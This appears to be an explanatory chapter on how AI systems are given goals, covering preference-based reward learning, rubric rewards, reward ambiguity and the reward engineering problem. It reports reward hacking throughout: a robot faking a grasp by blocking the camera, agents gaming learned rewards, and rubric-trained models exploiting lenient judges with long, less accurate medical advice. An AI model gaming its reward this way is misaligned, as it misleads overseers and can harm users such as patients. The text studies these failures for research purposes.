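An agent can complete some levels without any idea of the goal. StochasticGoose, which won the foundation's summer 2025 competition on a preview of the benchmark, formed no hypothesis about what winning meant. It trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and used it to search more efficiently for a win. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on the hidden games. That is more than GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in July, although the games were different.

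A score close to 100% is much harder to explain by lucky search. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Lucky search couldn't do this on levels that random play almost never completes, so Astra must have been acting on an idea of the win conditions that was correct, or close enough to work. We can't tell from the score when Astra settled on that idea or how many wrong guesses it made first.

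Researchers could isolate goal inference by telling one group of agents the win condition and comparing their scores with those of agents that have to find it. They could also ask an agent to state the win condition after each level, then check its answer on a new layout designed to tell the remaining guesses apart. The ablations of OPINE-World and Schema instead remove ways of learning the rules, planning and checking, all of which an agent would need even if it knew the goal.

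The games also make their goals unusually easy to infer. The prompt says that winning is possible, the first level teaches the basic idea, and every win condition is a rule that a computer can check. When too few testers finished a game, the foundation watched recordings to see where they got stuck and sent the game back to its developer for changes. This process favours goals that people can guess from general knowledge. This is reasonable for a test that compares AI with people, but it leaves few plausible goals, and an agent can soon tell from the level counter that it chose wrongly. People's wishes often have no fixed win condition, so an agent that misreads them may get no such correction.

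## Goals that people recognise but cannot describe

A computer can check whether an agent has won a game in ARC-AGI-3, but it has no rule for checking whether a backflip is graceful. Most people can still tell within seconds which of two attempts comes closer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgements to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip.

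### Learning a backflip from comparisons

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the current estimate of the reward function.
2. The program shows a person pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network adjusts the reward function to fit all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry model.

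The program trains several such networks and selects pairs of clips on which their predictions differ. It also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a person will choose the clip with the higher reward never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward.

Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons. The researchers judged these themselves in less than an hour, at under four seconds per comparison. Meanwhile, the robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Another agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro, where the normal score rewards overtaking.

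A backflip doesn't defy description entirely. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide)

Backroll is the speed of backward rotation, backslide is the speed of backward travel, and effort combines each joint's action with its speed. With effort and backslide at zero, a robot rotating at speed 4 earns a reward of 5.2 at a height of 1 and 5.8 at a height of 1.5. No term directly rewards landing upright. The robot did flip, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. This was the impression of people who had helped to develop the comparison method, and they did not measure elegance.

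The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward function captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, for example, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced very long rallies.

People can also misjudge what they see. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. It exploited an error of human depth perception, much as earlier robots had exploited the errors of success classifiers. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge distance. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* acknowledges that the agents could game the learned reward, and that the method failed on the games Qbert and Breakout.

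### Written criteria for open-ended answers

Long medical or scientific answers take much more effort to compare than one-second clips. Developers of language models therefore increasingly use rubrics, which break the quality of an answer into written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. In one version of the method, the reward is:

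reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq to avoid correcting the acidosis too quickly. The table applies their training weights to two hypothetical answers.

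| Criterion | Weight | Full explanation, wrong dose | Right dose, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
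| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **81%** | **19%** |

Every criterion is sensible, but the sum gives a high reward to an answer that could harm the patient.

Rubrics can still improve training. Gunjal and colleagues had the most success when the judge read all the criteria and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that gave such a score without a rubric, this method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond may be more informative, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics.

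A further experiment showed that much of the gain came from giving the judge a good answer to consult. On a held-out part of HealthBench, a model trained on direct scores achieved 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and turning that answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Criteria that named likely mistakes made no difference to the overall score, perhaps because it is hard to predict which mistakes a model will make.

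### Meeting the criteria and missing the quality

A model can exploit a rubric when the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or when the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by having three stronger models check the judge's decisions.

When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A common error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

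But better checking didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. When models compared answers from before and after training with the stronger judge, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts if they were given the rubric, but the original model's answers on 78.4% if they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

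The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on faults it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this encouraged long answers with more claims, including more false ones. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by changing the weights, and they trained only one model in each setting.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) varied how the criteria combine. Its researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics in the usual way and measured two HealthBench scores. Coverage, the score on criteria specific to each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on doctors' criteria that the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that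 a referral shouldn't be buried in a long text.

The researchers had found the incentive before training by editing the original model's answers. Naming an extra concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't restore their appropriateness.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric puts the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning in one group, and everything else in another. The answer with the wrong dose then gets no credit for the first group, and its reward drops from 81% to 51%. The reward for the short answer with the right dose drops to zero, so grouping can also remove credit that an answer deserves.

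The full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8. This is better than ordinary rubric training, but appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's.

Other remedies change the criteria or how often training uses them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random on each training step and uses a second, stronger judge to measure how much the training judge overrates the model. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. In October 2026, Xia, Xu and Shi reported in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some aspects of quality decline as the total score rises. They have answers compete on each aspect separately and use overall preferences to find aspects that the rubric missed.

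A simpler response would be to drop the rubric and reward whatever a strong judge prefers. However, judges without a rubric can disagree about what they recognise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives these figures for how often two judges preferred the untrained model after ordinary rubric training:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
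| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Rubric training seems to have improved writing but made medical advice worse. In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions, so neither judge is an obvious substitute for a description of quality.

### When people don't know their reasons

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Asking them for a longer description won't necessarily help, because the skill may never have depended on anything they could put into words.

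People can also give the wrong reason for a choice. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair over three times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings as a reason, and almost all of them denied it when the researchers suggested it.

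However, the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. People who examine the stockings from left to right may tend to favour the pair they saw most recently when they notice no difference. Their immediate reason would then be a judgement of quality, which is what they reported. The experiment is better evidence that people miss some influences on their choices than that the reasons they give are generally worthless.

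Methods that rely on descriptions are unreliable when people cannot give their reasons or give mistaken ones. These methods include instructions, rubrics, reward code that a language model writes from a person's account, and rationales such as those ReCouPLe uses. People can still provide comparisons, demonstrations and success examples, because they can judge a backflip or drape a cloth without explaining how. If they can recognise a finished state, they can also supply the starting point for a backward model or a reverse curriculum.

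### When several reward functions fit

Even perfect judgements may not identify a single reward function. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy equally good. Usually many other reward functions do too.

A house with two rooms is enough to prove that a difference can remain hidden. At each step, a robot either stays in its room or moves to the other. The reward function R gives 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Now give the kitchen a score Φ of 10 and the hall a score of 0, and construct a second reward function with the 1999 shaping formula and γ = 0.9:

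R′ = R + 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 |

R rewards being in the kitchen, while R′ rewards arriving there and penalises leaving. But over an endless trajectory, the positive Φ term from each step cancels the negative one from the next, after discounting. This leaves only −Φ for the starting room, which is the same for every trajectory that starts there. R and R′ therefore rank all such trajectories identically and by the same margins, so no expert demonstration, and no number of comparisons between complete trajectories from the same room, can distinguish them.

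This ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs to choose a policy, since the same policies are best under both functions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists other changes that preserve the ranking of policies, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Short clips can reveal some differences that complete trajectories do not. Under R, a one-step clip of entering the kitchen is worth the same as one of staying there, but under R′ it is worth 10 more. Skalse and co-authors (2023) worked out in general which differences each kind of evidence leaves unresolved and which of them matter for a given use.

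Adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. Such comparisons therefore can't determine the average reward, so Christiano and colleagues set it to zero. This choice would matter if the agent could end an attempt early, because a positive reward per step encourages it to continue and a negative one encourages it to stop. The researchers avoided the problem by making every attempt the same length.

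A more serious ambiguity arises when people don't choose perfectly. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they choose. Suppose someone always goes to the kitchen and stays there:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a robot maximising that reward does |
|---|---|---|
| R | Always takes the best action | Goes to the kitchen |
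| −R | Always takes the worst action | Stays in the hall |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one, since the absurd ones can be about as simple. A learner has to assume something about how people choose, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

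An agent therefore cannot recover the one true reward function from demonstrations, comparisons or the state of a room without such assumptions. This does not affect methods in which the designer supplies the goal, and an inferred reward function can still work well in situations similar to those people have judged. More varied evidence also helps if the remaining candidate reward functions make different predictions about it.

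### When one step is not enough

Some goals depend on a pattern across several steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent in a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state contains only the agent's position, no reward function on single transitions makes every policy that does this better than every policy that doesn't.

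A ring of two cells, A and B, shows why. Moving left or right from either cell leads to the other cell. Let a_L be the reward for moving left from A, b_R the reward for moving right from B, and so on. For an agent that starts in A, the policy "left in A, right in B" has the value:

V(LR) = (a_L + γb_R) / (1 − γ²)

The other three policies have the same form, and adding them in pairs gives:

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

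If a reward function made both consistent policies better than both mixed ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no such reward function exists.

The usual fix, as in the corridor, is to add a record of the past to the state. If the state includes the agent's previous direction, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction solves the problem. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never turns earns a return of 9, and one that turns once after its first step earns 8.1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the restriction as applying to reward functions that use the same states as the environment.

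Extra information enlarges the state space. Recording the last ten directions in the ring, for example, multiplies the number of states by about a thousand. When the designer doesn't know what to record, comparisons can help. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 comparisons to train a reward function that takes a trajectory's history into account. With this reward, Hopper learned a double backflip, which requires keeping track of the number of rotations. An agent whose learned reward depended only on single transitions failed.

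Another fix is to use several rewards, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies. In the ring, one reward could count steps to the left and another could count steps to the right, and a policy would be acceptable if it made either total as high as possible. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward function can replace such a combination only when the combination amounts to a weighted sum of the rewards, which this one doesn't.

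The limitation applies to sets and rankings of policies. If the designer wants one policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a reward function can express this by rewarding that action. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a reward function can express a given task and to construct one if it can, but it requires a complete description of the environment. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets were impossible to express, so the problem isn't confined to specially designed examples.

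This problem affects any method that ends up assigning rewards to single transitions, whether the evidence is words, examples of success or the state of a room. Methods that judge a whole trajectory avoid it. So do most methods for training language models on written answers, because the state already includes everything the model has written.

### Goals that are never finished

A robot that promises to return a neighbour's ladder can finish the task, but a robot that promises never to repeat a secret is never finished, because it may still break the promise tomorrow. The same is true of a promise never to cause a particular kind of harm. A photograph of the robot standing in the kitchen can't serve as an example of success, because it would look the same if the robot had revealed the secret an hour earlier.

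Even the ladder example is difficult, because a picture of the ladder in the neighbour's shed doesn't show whether the robot returned it or the neighbour fetched it. To tell whether someone has kept a promise, an agent needs a record of what they promised and what they did. As with the ring, adding this record to the state can help, but an open-ended promise still has no final state.

A designer could instead penalise violations. Suppose the agent loses 100 points for revealing the secret and γ is 0.9. A violation 50 steps from now lowers the agent's discounted total by only about 0.5 points, so the agent will accept it in return for 1 point now. Raising the penalty raises the reward needed to make the agent break its promise, but a large enough reward will still do so. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward function generally can't give one goal absolute priority over another.

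A goal can also be about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Suppose a robot can go through a door that closes behind it. The robot may go through if the door has a handle on the far side, but otherwise it should stay where it is. Going through looks the same in a house with the handle as in a house without it, yet the reward should be different. A designer who knows a house's layout can write a suitable reward function for that house, but no single reward function on ordinary transitions works in every house.

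Success examples, backward models that start from the goal, and reverse curricula all require a finished state, so they do not work for goals with no end. A designer could still run a backward model from a harmful state to find the steps that lead there, but only if they know what the harm looks like. People can also state a prohibition directly in words, or compare trajectories in which someone keeps or breaks a promise. One- or two-second clips will rarely contain a violation, so the agent may need longer or specially chosen ones. An intact vase can also be evidence of a goal with no end.

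### The reward engineering problem

In 2016, a year before the backflip, Paul Christiano considered how to reward good behaviour when no simple goal is available. Following earlier work by Daniel Dewey, he called this the "reward engineering problem". An agent acts, and an evaluation process gives the record of its behaviour a reward between 0 and 1. The problem is to design the evaluation so that an agent that learns to earn a high reward also behaves well.

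Christiano made the problem easier by assuming that the designer can consult an evaluator who makes good decisions and is smarter than the agent. He also allowed the evaluation to be very expensive. He considered three approaches, each of which runs into difficulty even so:

- **Direct supervision.** The evaluator scores the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent has to draw an original picture and instead alters an existing one. The agent needs to have seen only that one picture, but the evaluator may have to search every picture in the world to discover the copying.
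- **Imitation.** The agent copies the evaluator. If the evaluator stacks blocks quickly and the tower stands 99% of the time, a clumsier agent that copies this speed may knock it over every time. It should work more slowly, but the evaluator never demonstrates that. Checking whether an imitation is good enough can also be as hard as spotting the copied picture.
- **Inferring the reward function.** The agent works out what the evaluator wants from its behaviour. An evaluator that always builds a perfect tower never reveals whether height or stability matters more when the agent can't achieve both.

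For direct supervision, Christiano suggested letting the evaluator see how the agent reached its decision, or training the agent to explain it. In the copying example, the agent could point out which existing pictures resemble its own. But he recognised that an honest explanation may lower the agent's score.

Critics add that if training rewards explanations that win the evaluator's approval, explanations become another way to exploit the evaluator's biases. Inspecting the agent's internal workings would avoid relying on its own account, but people would have to understand what they found. As agents improve, it also becomes harder to ensure that the evaluator is smarter than the agent, unless people have help with their judgements.

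Another objection is that developers may not need to solve the problem, because they could build useful systems without training them to maximise a reward. That remains possible, but developers still rely on rewards for open-ended work, as rubric training shows. Others object that even a correct reward function may not be enough. An agent can earn high rewards by pursuing something that coincides with the intended goal only during training, and then behave badly when the two no longer coincide.

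The false grasp is a small example of Christiano's main concern. The people judging the robot knew what grasping was but couldn't see the gap between the hand and the object. The white lines helped because they gave people information about the scene that didn't come from the robot.
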